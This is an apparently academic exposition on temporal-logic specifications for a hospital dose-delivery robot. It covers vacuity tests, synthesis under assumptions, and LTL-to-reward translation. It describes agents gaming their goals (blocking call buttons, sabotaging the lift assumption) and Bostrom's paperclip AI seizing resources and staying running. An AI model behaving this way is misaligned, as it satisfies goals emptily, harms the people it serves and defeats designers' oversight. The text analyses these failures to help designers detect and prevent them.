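| 4 | 0.130 | 0.346 | 0.525 | 0.870 |

An agent that maximises the probability of "exactly once" tries twice. Another attempt helps if no dose has got through and does harm if exactly one has, so the agent tries again as long as the first case is more likely. The probabilities of these two cases are 0.6 and 0.4 after one attempt, so it tries again. After two attempts they are 0.36 and 0.48, so it stops. The patient therefore gets a double dose with probability 0.16, even though the formula is correct and the agent optimises it perfectly.

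Less reliable equipment makes this worse. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the best number of attempts is nine (ten does equally well). With nine attempts, the probability of exactly one dose is about 0.39, and the probability of two or more is about 0.23.

"Exactly once" is false both for no dose and for two doses, but a doctor may consider a double dose much worse than a missed one. If a missed dose has a harm of 1 and a double dose has a harm of c, one attempt has an expected harm of 0.6 and two attempts have 0.36 + 0.16c. The second attempt is a mistake if c is above 1.5. The formula doesn't include c, so the designer has to specify how much worse a double dose is in some other way.

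The other meanings of "once" lead to different numbers of attempts. Under "at most once", zero attempts and one attempt are both certain to succeed, so any penalty for attempting makes zero the better choice. Under "at least once", each further attempt multiplies the probability of failure by 0.6, so the robot never has a reason to stop. A hundred attempts would deliver 40 doses on average.

The formula F(d ∧ X G ¬d), the mistaken version of "exactly once", has no best policy. If the robot makes n attempts and then stops, the formula holds whenever at least one attempt succeeded, so n + 1 attempts are always better than n. But a robot that never stops trying will, with probability 1, succeed infinitely often, so there is no last handover and the formula is false.

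If the goal requires exactly one attempt instead of exactly one success, the robot will try once and stop. This prevents a double dose, but the patient goes without a dose 60% of the time. A better remedy is to let the robot see whether a dose has arrived. It can then try until one does and stop, which raises its probability of delivering exactly one dose within n attempts to the figure in the last column. With four attempts, the probability is 0.870 instead of 0.346.

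### One million paperclips

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also makes an argument based on uncertainty about success. Bostrom imagined an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which leads it to turn the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. He argued that the AI might not stop even if it were asked for a fixed number, such as one million. A reasonable agent never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again has a higher expected utility than halting. The AI could then take over more and more resources for the sake of a modest goal, which Bostrom called "infrastructure profusion".

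Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.01 to its count being wrong, and each recount finds and corrects any remaining error nine times out of ten. One recount raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, the next to 0.9999, and so on without reaching 1. The dose robot stopped after two attempts because a third might have spoiled a success. Careful recounting can't spoil a success, so the AI has no reason to stop even when its goal is exactly one million.

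The agent also has a reason to keep running. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent with a goal for the future can often make success more likely by still being around, even if it places no value on its own survival. This would apply to an AI that is still checking its paperclips.

The argument assumes that the AI has no other goals. Suppose each recount carries a penalty of a millionth of the value of success. After four recounts, the probability of error is one in a million. A fifth would reduce it by only nine-tenths of a millionth, which is worth less than the penalty, so the AI stops. But the penalty has to cover everything the designer wants to protect. If the AI is penalised for using electricity but not for the land it builds on, it will economise only on electricity. Bostrom made an exception for goals that penalise strategies with very wide-ranging effects,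 which is a similar penalty but much harder to define.

*Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group, collects further replies, including a proposal to use short time horizons. If the goal is to have made exactly one million paperclips by midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can affect the result. But it would still have a reason to use every available resource until then. Also, an agent that never rules out an error in its count should not rule out an error in its clock, so it might keep checking for a while after midnight.

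Some participants preferred satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough, and one suggested accepting a certainty such as 95%. Another objected that if there is a single best option, an optimiser would still take it. A threshold changes this only if the agent assigns no extra value to certainty above it. The agent is then indifferent between counting again and stopping, much as a robot with the goal F d is indifferent between delivering today and next year. Even a small penalty for activity would make it prefer to stop.

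Another participant proposed asking the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The participant argued that an AI able to understand "make ten paperclips" should be able to understand the rest. In the group's summary of Bostrom, the reply to a similar objection is that the AI may know what the designers meant, but its goal is what they programmed. The extra condition is easy to write in a temporal formula as G ¬h, where h means that the AI is disturbing the world. The labelling function for h is hard to write because it has to recognise every kind of disturbance, whereas the one for paperclips only has to recognise paperclips.

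## Checking that the goal cannot be met emptily

A formula can express what its author meant and still be true for the wrong reason. The response rule, G(r → F d), is true when the robot answers every request for a dose. It is also true if nobody on the ward ever asks, if the robot has parked in front of the call buttons so that nobody can use them, or if the robot hands out doses around the clock regardless of who wants one.

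An optimiser may even prefer blocking the buttons to answering requests, because no request can go unanswered if nobody makes one. It may end a run early for the same reason.

### The replacement test

Hardware designs can also pass a check for a reason nobody intended, a problem that verification engineers met in the 1990s. Beer and colleagues published a test for it in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi generalised it into the version that most commercial tools use. In our case, the system being tested is the robot together with its ward, and it satisfies a formula if every trace it can produce does. The test replaces one part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy. If the system still satisfies this harder formula, the replaced part made no difference, and the system satisfies the original formula vacuously.

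For a proposition that occurs once, the hardest replacement is "false" if it stands under an even number of negations and "true" if it stands under an odd number. Since r → F d is short for ¬r ∨ F d, r stands under one negation and d under none. The response rule therefore has two harder versions:

- Replacing r with "true" gives G F d, "the robot hands over doses again and again, whether or not anyone asks".
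- Replacing d with "false" gives G ¬r, "nobody ever asks".

A system passes if it satisfies the response rule but neither of the two harder versions. It must therefore be able to produce a trace that violates each harder version. Engineers call such a trace an interesting witness. A witness for r is a trace in which the handovers eventually stop, F G ¬d. A witness for d is a trace that contains a request, F r. The trace {k} {k, r} {d} {k} is both, because it contains a request and has no handovers after the first.

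The test is easy to run by hand on a small system. Take three robots that start in the dock with no request:

- **Attentive:** after {k} comes either {k} or {k, r}. After {k, r} comes {d}, and after {d} comes {k}.
- **Clockwork:** after {k} or {k, r} comes {d}, and after {d} comes either {k} or {k, r}.
- **Blocking:** the robot has disabled the call buttons, and every step is {k}.

Checking G F d means looking for a loop that avoids {d}. The attentive robot has one, because it can stay in the dock for ever, but every loop of the clockwork robot passes through {d}. Checking G ¬r means finding out whether the system can reach {k, r}.

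| Robot | G(r → F d) | G F d | G ¬r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | true | false | false | Not vacuous |
| Clockwork | true | true | false | Vacuous: requests play no role |
| Blocking | true | false | true | Vacuous: handovers play no role |

The test shows that no request can occur. Somebody still has to find out why, because the last row would look the same if the buttons worked and everyone on the ward were healthy.

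The test takes little more computation than verification itself. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) considers parts of a formula that affect its truth in only one direction, as r and d do here. For these, it is enough to run a model checker (a program that decides whether a system satisfies a formula) once with the part replaced by "true" and once with it replaced by "false". If both runs give the same answer, the part doesn't affect whether the system satisfies the formula. The engineer can also get a witness from a model checker by having it check the claim that no witness exists, since the counterexample it returns is a witness. *LASA* (2025), which deals with security properties that language models write for chips, describes the same test and uses G(p → F q) as its example.

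A single witness is enough for a pass, so a pass means less than it may seem to. Suppose a robot answers the first request properly and then permanently disables the buttons. It can produce {k} {k, r} {d} {k}, so it passes on both counts.

When a proposition occurs more than once, an engineer also has to judge what to replace. The engineer can replace one occurrence at a time, or all of them together with an arbitrary pattern of true and false. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, 2008) reports that experience has produced no single best definition of vacuity, and lets the user choose.

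Fisman and colleagues also showed how to test a formula before any system exists. They call a formula inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to one of its harder versions. Suppose one author writes G(r → F d) and another, worried about patients too ill to press a button, adds G(¬r → F d). Together the two rules are equivalent to G F d, which doesn't mention r, so every robot that satisfies them does so vacuously. Conversely, they proved that if every system that satisfies a formula does so vacuously, then there is one part of the formula that matters in none of those systems. Otherwise each part would matter in some system, and one could combine these systems into a single system that may start as any of them. Every part would matter in the combined system, so it would satisfy the formula non-vacuously.

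The response rule on its own passes this test. It isn't equivalent to G F d or to G ¬r, so whether it holds emptily depends on the robot.

### Why automatic construction finds empty solutions

Verification checks an existing robot, while in synthesis a program constructs the robot's controller from the formula alone. The designer divides the propositions into inputs, such as r, and outputs, such as d and k. The program searches for a rule that sets the outputs so that the formula is true whatever the inputs are. If there is such a rule, the formula is realizable.

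Making r an input rules out the blocking robot, at least in the formal model, because the controller can't set r. It doesn't rule out the clockwork robot, which synthesis tends to find. A common method, bounded synthesis, limits the controller to a given number of states, and designers usually try small numbers first. A controller that hands over a dose at every step needs only one state, while one that responds to requests needs another to record that somebody is waiting.

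Two wards make the point a little less trivially. Let the robot answer requests r₁ from one ward and r₂ from the other, with handovers d₁ and d₂ that can't happen at the same time:

G(r₁ → F d₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F d₂) ∧ G ¬(d₁ ∧ d₂)

The smallest controller for a specification of this form has two states and alternates between d₁ and d₂ for ever, regardless of the requests.

The designer can't put the witness into the formula, because LTL can't express the requirement that the handovers stop on at least one trace. Adding F G ¬d to the response rule would require them to stop on every trace, and no robot can manage that while answering patients who never stop asking.

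No other LTL formula is true of exactly those robots that satisfy the response rule and have a witness for r. Suppose χ were such a formula. One robot hands over doses at every step if there is a request at step 0, and otherwise behaves attentively. A second robot swaps these two cases. Both have a witness, so χ is true of all their traces. But every trace of a robot that always hands over doses is also a trace of one of these two. So χ would be true of that robot as well, although it has no witness.

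### Requiring a witness

Non-vacuous synthesis avoids this by adding a second requirement. Every trace must still satisfy the formula, but for each stricter version of the formula, at least one trace must violate that version. The program passes both requirements to a constraint solver, which must choose the controller's moves and mark a looping path as the witness.

One witness is a low standard, so the method also compares controllers. Controller A is less vacuous than controller B if every input sequence that produces a witness with B also produces one with A, and at least one other input sequence produces a witness only with A. The program can build a controller, search for a less vacuous one, and repeat until it finds none of the permitted size. For some formulas, the process would never end without a size limit, because a larger controller can always do better. For others, it leaves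 several controllers that this comparison cannot rank.

For the response rule, the attentive robot is as good as possible. It produces a witness whenever the number of requests is finite, and no robot that satisfies the rule can produce one when requests keep coming. But a robot that hands out a thousand unrequested doses before stopping ranks equally high, because F G ¬d only requires handovers to stop eventually.

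Researchers built the method into a synthesis program called PARTY and tested whether the resulting controllers would satisfy rules that a designer had forgotten to include. They took three complete specifications for an arbiter, a device that grants requests from two clients, and deleted some of the rules, such as those against unnecessary grants. They then ran the method on what was left. In all three cases it produced a controller that satisfied the deleted rules, after three, four and one rounds of improvement.

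This result is promising, but it comes from three small examples in which the researchers chose what to delete, and they say that nothing guarantees it in general. Small controllers may also have helped, since a machine with few states has little room for a thousand spare doses. The extra computing time looks tolerable. On 164 benchmark specifications with a one-hour limit, ordinary bounded synthesis found controllers for 85, and the non-vacuous version ran out of time on only three of those.

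### Winning by making the assumption false

Few robots can keep an unconditional promise. The hospital robot can't reach the upper floors if the lift is never free, so the designer may write a goal of the form A → B, where A is an assumption about the surroundings and B is what the robot guarantees in return. With l for "the lift is free", the goal could be

G F l → G(r → F d),

Suppose the goal is "if the lift is free again and again, every request eventually gets a handover". A robot can make the condition, G F l, false by parking in the lift doorway for ever. The implication is then true even if the robot never hands over a dose.

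*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Sabotage can also be quieter than parking in a lift. One of their examples, in the robot's terms, is

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W d))) → G(r → X d).

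The designer assumes that patients keep making requests and that nobody repeats a request before a dose has come. If both assumptions hold, the robot must answer each request at the next step. Now suppose the robot never delivers anything. After the first request, the patients either ask again and break the second assumption, or stop asking and break the first. If they never ask at all, they also break the first. One assumption is false whatever the patients do, so a robot that does nothing satisfies the formula.

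The replacement test detects this robot. If we replace the guarantee with "false", A → B becomes ¬A, and every trace of the idle robot satisfies ¬A. The test doesn't detect a robot that sabotages the assumption only on busy nights, because a single night on which the assumption holds provides a witness, a trace that violates ¬A.

### Four requirements for a decent system

Bloem and colleagues argue that A → B captures correctness and little else. They propose four requirements:

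- **Be Correct.** The system fulfils the guarantees if the assumptions hold. The formula A → B requires only this.
- **Don't Be Lazy.** The system fulfils the guarantees as well as it can even when the assumptions fail. Their example is a flight control system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When too many planes arrive, the plain implication allows it to stop serving all of them.
- **Never Give Up.** If the system can't enforce a guarantee against the worst possible surroundings, it still tries, since the worst may not happen. Suppose that the robot should hold out a dose at infinitely many steps just before a nurse walks in. It can't make nurses walk in, so ordinary synthesis only reports that the goal is unrealizable. Holding out a dose often is plainly better than never doing so.
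- **Cooperate.** The system allows or helps its surroundings to keep the assumptions.

They describe the difference with tables of payoffs, whose numbers express only an order of preference. In the case of the lift:

| Outcome | Plain A → B | Extra credit for the guarantee | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift free again and again, requests answered | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lift blocked, requests answered | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
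| Lift free again and again, a request unanswered | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lift blocked, a request unanswered | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An optimiser behaves differently under each of these columns. Let p be the probability that the robot answers every request if it leaves the lift alone, and suppose that blocking the lift leaves some request unanswered. Under the plain implication, leaving the lift alone has an expected value of p and blocking it has a value of 1, so the robot blocks the lift unless it is certain to succeed. With extra credit for the guarantee, leaving the lift alone has an expected value of 2p, so the robot still blocks it if p is below one half. (The threshold of one half depends on the exact numbers, but with any numbers in this order there is some p below which blocking the lift has the higher expected value.) Under the cooperative payoffs, leaving the lift alone has an expected value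 of at least 0.25 and blocking it has a value of 0, so the robot never blocks the lift.

The cooperative column looks right for a hospital, but it doesn't provide a method for building a controller. None of the eleven existing approaches that Bloem and colleagues compared met all four requirements.

### Remedies for broken assumptions

Changing how the implication works helps in some cases. Many synthesis tools use GR(1), a restricted part of LTL in which assumptions and guarantees combine safety properties with conditions that must hold again and again. Its usual reading requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the surroundings keep their safety assumptions. This rules out the idle robot in the example with G(r → X d), because the robot breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before any patient has broken a safety assumption. But this reading doesn't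 protect the response rule. If the designer changes X d to F d, there is no step at which the robot has broken its guarantee, so doing nothing works again.

A more dependable remedy is to write assumptions that the robot cannot break. Synthesis researchers call a specification well-separated if no controller can force its surroundings to violate the assumptions. *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to test this with the synthesis program. The test replaces the guarantee with "false" and searches for a controller from each state that the surroundings can be in. If A stands for the assumptions, the specification becomes A → false, which a controller can satisfy only by making A false. If the program finds a controller, the assumptions can be broken and need rewriting.

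The paper's own factory example fails the test. A robot arm carries two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press. The specification requires the arm to keep producing finished products of both types, assuming that raw products keep arriving. To keep the model finite, each finished product returns as a raw one. The supply of raw products then depends on the arm finishing some, so an arm that does nothing breaks the assumption and thereby satisfies the specification. The paper suggests assuming instead that every product placed in the out tray eventually reappears in the in tray. The environment can satisfy this assumption whatever the arm does.

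The lift needs similar treatment. Let b mean that the robot is blocking it. The assumption G F(l ∨ b) holds if, infinitely often, the lift is free or the robot is blocking it. Blocking the lift no longer makes the assumption false, so a robot that blocks it must still give every patient a dose to meet the goal.

Sometimes the designer can't find such an assumption, because the surroundings really do depend on the robot. The alternative is then to restrict the controller. D'Ippolito and colleagues define two standards:

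- A **best-effort** controller may leave the assumptions impossible to keep after some beginning of a run only if no other successful controller could have kept them possible after that same beginning.
- An **assumption-preserving** controller never makes the assumptions impossible while the surroundings could still have kept them without breaking the safety goals.

The second standard is stricter. The hospital might have a wing where the robot can't make its deliveries unless it keeps the lift to itself. A robot that enters the wing and blocks the lift still counts as best-effort, because once it is there, no successful controller could leave the lift free. An assumption-preserving robot would have to stay out. If the assumptions pass the "false" test, every controller that solves the problem meets both standards, so the designer needn't check them separately. Bloem and colleagues consider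 passing that test a rather strong condition.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) builds a similar restriction into the algorithm, without changing the logic or the specification. The algorithm computes only strategies that don't win by preventing the surroundings from fulfilling their assumptions. This deals with Cooperate but not with Don't Be Lazy, because the controller still doesn't have to fulfil its guarantees unless all the assumptions hold. If the lift breaks down by itself, a robot using such a strategy may still go back to its dock and ignore the patients on its own floor.

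### How often these faults occur

The best evidence from practice comes from a university class. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students through a semester of working with Spectra, a synthesis tool. The students had strong programming backgrounds but no experience with formal methods. In pairs, they wrote specifications for patrolling robots, a robot vacuum cleaner and a road junction, then ran the resulting controllers in simulations. They produced 599 versions of 88 specifications.

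Of these versions, 12% were unrealizable, which is easy to notice because the tool produces no controller. Six of the ten teams also reported specifications that weren't well-separated. Ma'ayan and Maoz give no rate for this problem, but say it was less frequent than unrealizability. It was harder to notice because the tool still builds a controller, and in many cases the students found the problem only after watching the controller run for some time. One team found that the controller built from a realizable specification met none of the guarantees.

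Another team assumed that an engine fault disappears at the same step that the robot reaches its starting point. Whether the fault disappears can't depend on where the robot is about to go, so the robot could break the assumption just by arriving. Allowing the fault one more step to disappear solved the problem.

The two faults may be connected. When a specification was unrealizable, one team repaired it by adding assumptions, for instance that the fog over the junction would lift again and again. A traffic light controller can't break that assumption because it can't affect fog, but a controller might be able to break other assumptions added this way.

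Every participant also reported bugs in specifications that were realizable, well-separated and, in the students' view, correct. One team had written assumptions where it meant guarantees. For another, some problems appeared only once in many runs, so the team kept building on rules it wrongly thought were working. Spectra can show how a controller would break the assumptions, but one team got an explanation with more than 150 states and couldn't follow it.

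These were students using one tool, and the study counted complaints more carefully than faults, so the numbers are weak evidence about professionals. Vacuity in the narrow sense may be rarer in industry. In a check of more than 200 requirements for ten automotive components at Bosch, eight components had no vacuity, one had a single case, and the software couldn't handle the other. But engineers, not an optimiser, were going to build those systems.

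### A checklist

Running the tests in the order below takes the least work, because the early ones need only the formula. The third is worth repeating whenever somebody adds an assumption.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the formula with its own harder versions | Parts that can never matter | Rules such as G(r → F d), which are empty only with certain robots |
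| 2. Ask whether any controller can satisfy the formula | Goals that conflict or demand too much | Controllers that succeed by clockwork or sabotage |
| 3. Replace the guarantee with "false" and ask for a controller | Assumptions that the robot can break | Influence that the model leaves out, such as a robot's body in front of a call button |
| 4. Run the replacement test on the finished robot | Robots that ignore every request or prevent every request | A robot that serves one patient and then disables the buttons |
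| 5. Show the witnesses to somebody who knows the ward | Runs that satisfy the formula and would alarm a nurse | Behaviour that none of the chosen traces contains |
| 6. Break each assumption on purpose, for example by switching off the lift | Robots that stop trying | Breakdowns that nobody thought to stage |

The trainers of a learned robot may have no model from which to compute all the traces, so they have to replace the fourth test with trials. On a night without requests, the doses should stay in the dock. On another night, the trainers can send requests from a device the robot can't reach and compare the number sent with the number the labelling function recorded. If some are missing, the robot may be suppressing requests. Neither the trials nor the table limits how long the robot can take to answer a request.

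## Turning the formula into a reward

A reinforcement learner needs a numerical reward after every step, and a formula such as G(r → F d), "every request eventually gets a handover", doesn't supply one. Software can convert the formula into rewards automatically, but the agent then maximises its total reward rather than the probability of satisfying the formula. Depending on the conversion, the behaviour that earns the most reward can differ from the behaviour most likely to satisfy the formula.

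### From formula to automaton to reward

The conversion starts by translating the formula into an automaton. For the response rule, two states are enough: "clear", when no request is outstanding, and "waiting". The automaton starts in "clear" and reads one time step at a time:

| Current state | Propositions at this step | Next state | Accepting transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | r but not d | Waiting | no |
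| Clear | anything else | Clear | yes |
| Waiting | d | Clear | yes |
| Waiting | no d | Waiting | no |

The automaton accepts a trace if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often, which is called a Büchi condition. On the trace {k} {k, r} {d} {k}, with the last step repeated for ever, every transition except the second is accepting. If the robot never answers the request, the automaton stays in "waiting" and rejects the trace.

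The next step combines the automaton with the environment. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them under each action. Each state of the combined system, called the product, pairs an environment state with an automaton state. If the ward has 50 states, the product has up to 100. Being in the corridor with a request outstanding is a different state from being there without one, so the robot can learn to behave differently in the two cases. Nobody has to build the product in advance, because the software can update the automaton as the robot moves.

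Finally, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay.

This reward creates preferences that the formula doesn't contain. Suppose a request comes every ten steps and the robot hands over a dose three steps after each one. Three of every ten transitions are then non-accepting, so the robot earns 0.7 per step on average. It would earn more by delivering faster, which is a useful incentive that the formula lacks. But a robot that blocks the call buttons earns 1 per step. Blocking the buttons and answering every request satisfy the formula equally well, but blocking earns more reward. The same is true of handing out doses at every step. A designer who has tested the formula for vacuous satisfaction therefore has to test the reward as well.

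### The first translation for general LTL goals

Some formulas, such as F G k ("eventually docked for good"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton, because the automaton would have to recognise the final docking when it happens, without knowing the future. Every LTL formula does have a deterministic Rabin automaton, which uses a list of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set of states. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. F G k needs only one pair, with a good state entered at each docked step and a bad state entered at each undocked step.

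Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, turned this condition into rewards. For each pair, they gave a positive reward in the good set, a negative one in the bad set and zero elsewhere, and trained a separate policy on each reward function. In their main theorem, they claimed that if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, then for at least one pair every optimal policy does too, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. The idea was that a high discount factor would keep the agent returning to the good set, and the penalty would eventually keep it out of the bad one.

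The theorem is false. Hahn, Perez and colleagues gave two counterexamples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018). One relies on the separate reward for each pair. An agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid and must settle permanently in either of the neighbouring corners, A or B, without ever entering the opposite corner. At each step it can rest or go, and going takes it to one of the two neighbouring corners at random. If it goes once and then rests, it satisfies the goal with certainty.

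But settling in A and settling in B belong to different Rabin pairs, so each reward function rewards only one of them. An agent rewarded for settling in A leaves again if it lands in B. If both directions are equally likely, half of these attempts end in the forbidden corner and the other half take it back to the start. Its probability V of settling in A therefore satisfies V = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 2/3. An agent rewarded for settling in B does no better.

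### The office patrol

The other counterexample needs only one good set and no bad set. In the paper on omega-regular reward machines, Hahn and colleagues illustrated it with a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. A wire dangling from the ceiling blocks the way between rooms A and B. The robot can reach B from A through the other two rooms and then retrace its steps. It can also try to repair the wire, which opens a shorter round but disables the robot with probability 1/5. The temporal goal is to keep completing rounds forever, and the robot earns a reward for each one.

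Suppose that a safe round takes 20 steps and a short one 12, that the repair takes no extra time, and that the robot earns 1 at the end of each round. The two policies have these values:

- Safe: γ²⁰ + γ⁴⁰ + γ⁶⁰ + … = γ²⁰/(1 − γ²⁰)
- Risky: 0.8 × γ¹²/(1 − γ¹²)

| Discount factor | Safe | Risky | Risky divided by safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.68 |
| 0.999 | 49.5 | 66.2 | 1.34 |
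| 0.9999 | 499.5 | 666.2 | 1.33 |

The robot attempts the repair in every row, although this lowers its probability of satisfying the goal from 1 to 0.8. As the discount factor approaches 1, the ratio in the last column falls towards 0.8 × 20/12 = 4/3 but never goes below it. A higher discount factor gives more weight to the distant future, where a robot that survives the repair completes five rounds for every three on the safe route. This outweighs the one-in-five chance of completing none. With these round lengths, the repair would give a higher expected reward than the safe route at every discount factor as long as it disabled the robot less than 40% of the time.

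For a goal the robot has to achieve only once, raising the discount factor does help. Suppose one route to the patient takes 12 steps and always works, and another takes 4 steps and works with probability 0.95. With a single reward of 1 for the handover, the safe route is worth 0.886 and the risky one 0.913 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, they are worth 0.988 and 0.946, so the robot chooses the safe route. As γ approaches 1, the discounting of a single reward disappears and only the probability of receiving it matters. In the patrol, the rewards continue forever, so their frequency still matters.

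A designer could add a penalty for disabling the robot, but to make the safe route better, it would have to exceed about 84 at a discount factor of 0.999 and about 834 at 0.9999. The required penalty also depends on the round lengths and the risk, which the learner doesn't know at the start. Sadigh and colleagues' translation includes no such penalty because this goal has no bad set to attach it to.

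### Rewards that measure satisfaction

Hahn and colleagues also proposed a corrected scheme. After each accepting transition, the training software ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and if it does, gives the agent a reward of 1. Otherwise the run continues. There is no other reward and no discounting over time. An agent that makes only n accepting transitions receives the reward with probability 1 − ζⁿ, while one that makes them forever receives it with probability 1, however far apart they are.

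In the patrol, the safe policy is then worth 1. The risky policy is worth 0.8, assuming a failed repair comes before the first completed round. The robot therefore leaves the wire alone, however long the rounds are.

They proved that, once ζ is above some threshold, any policy that maximises the probability of reward also maximises the probability of satisfaction. The threshold matters because an agent can make some accepting transitions before it fails. If it makes 20 and then fails for good, it still gets the reward with probability 0.88 at ζ = 0.9, 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999. One of their experiments tested a similar case, in which one path had many accepting transitions but led to failure and the other led to success. Any ζ would work in theory, because the successful path had a value of exactly 1, but with 20,000 training episodes and a low ζ, the learning program couldn't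 distinguish the two paths and chose between them at random. At higher values of ζ, it switched abruptly to the successful path.

The scheme does not use bad sets, so it needs an automaton with a Büchi condition even for formulas such as F G k. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton provides this by letting the agent guess. For F G k, the agent has an extra action that declares it will stay docked from now on. After the declaration, every docked step is accepting and a single undocked step makes the run fail. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses automata of this type, on the grounds that turning a Rabin condition into a reward for the agent to maximise is difficult and perhaps impossible.

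A different way of discounting gives the same values. The agent receives 1 − ζ at each accepting transition, and the software discounts by ζ only when such a transition occurs, not at every step. An endless series of accepting transitions is then worth (1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + ζ² + …) = 1. Voloshin, Verma and Yue call this eventual discounting. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) suggests a similar rule, with a discount factor below 1 in states where the agent receives a reward and 1 elsewhere. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also derives both the rewards and the discounting from the formula, and proves that a standard learning algorithm converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

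These methods have two drawbacks. The first is that the reward comes late. At ζ = 0.99, the patrolling robot has to complete 100 safe rounds on average, or 2,000 steps, before it receives its single reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that their scheme therefore needs long training episodes, and they devised earlier rewards that amount to this kind of selective discount.

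The other drawback is that the agent no longer has any reason to hurry, so the tie between waiting and acting returns. Hahn and colleagues' software, Mungojerrie, breaks such ties by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value. A robot that chose between "wait" and "hand over" this way would wait only one step on average, but because of the tie-breaking rule, not the goal.

### What finite experience can establish

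An agent may not learn a good policy in a reasonable time, even if its reward measures satisfaction perfectly. Suppose the robot must choose between two docks, and its goal is G k, to stay docked for ever. The brake never slips in the first dock, but in the second it slips with probability one in a million at each step. Choosing the first dock satisfies the goal with probability 1, and choosing the second satisfies it with probability 0, because the brake there is bound to slip eventually.

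If the robot tries each dock for 10,000 steps, there is a 99% chance that neither brake slips. In that case, it would have seen exactly the same thing in a building where the docks were swapped. Whichever dock it prefers, it is wrong in one of the two buildings, and its error there is as large as possible. Longer trials don't solve the problem, because for any trial length, a brake could slip too rarely to be detected. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, used an example of this form to argue that LTL is too unforgiving for learning.

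A common guarantee in learning theory is that, after a number of trials that one can calculate in advance, the policy is very probably close to optimal. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin later proved that no algorithm can offer this guarantee for an LTL goal in every environment unless a fixed number of steps always settles whether the goal has been met. F[0,12] d, a handover within twelve steps, meets this condition, but F d and G k do not. Alur and colleagues reached a similar negative conclusion for safety properties in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*.

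These results allow learning that succeeds in the limit. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) presents an algorithm whose policies eventually become optimal for any LTL goal. Nobody can say in advance how long this will take in an unknown building, but knowledge about the building can help. If an engineer can rule out slip probabilities between 0 and 0.001, then 10,000 steps without a slip are strong evidence that the brakes never slip, because brakes with a slip probability of 0.001 or more would pass that test less than once in 20,000 times.

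### Geometric LTL

Littman and colleagues proposed changing the meaning of the operators so that an agent can learn to satisfy them. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a fixed probability e of expiring at every step, so it lasts 1/e steps on average. "Eventually d" is true if a handover happens before the operator expires. "Always k" is true if the robot stays docked until the operator expires.

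With e = 0.001, the perfect dock satisfies "always k" with probability 1, and the dock with the one-in-a-million slip satisfies it with probability about e/(e + 0.000001), or 0.999. The two docks are now almost equally good, so a learner that confuses them makes only a small mistake. Most hospitals would also consider a brake that slips once in a million steps hardly worse than one that never slips.

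Random expiry avoids two problems with a fixed deadline. If "always" lasted for exactly 1,000 steps, a robot that counted steps could leave its dock at step 1,001 without any loss, and the product would need a separate state for each number of steps. With random expiry, the robot never knows when it is free to leave, and steps don't need to be counted.

But the new operators bring back the trade-off between speed and reliability. A handover after t steps comes in time with probability (1 − e)ᵗ, the same factor as discounting with γ = 1 − e. With e = 0.01, the robot again prefers the 4-step route that works 95% of the time to the 12-step route that always works. The designer has to choose e, which sets how long the goal matters.

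### What a reward for the current state cannot express

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Littman and colleagues give a simple task for which such rewards fail. An agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way. One route passes through a bad state for a single step and then always reaches the goal. On the other, the agent enters a bad state with probability p and stays there for ever, but otherwise reaches the goal without entering one. The first route never meets the requirement and the second meets it with probability 1 − p, so the second is better whenever p is below 1.

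Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses r at each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of γ = 0.8. If the probability p of slipping on the second route is 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 makes the agent choose that route. If p = 0.3, no penalty does, because the second route then has an average of p/(1 − γ) = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 steps in a bad state, after discounting, while the first route has one. A larger penalty therefore makes the second route even less attractive to the agent. With a higher discount factor, penalties fail at smaller values of p. At γ = 0.99, no penalty works if p is 0.01 or more.

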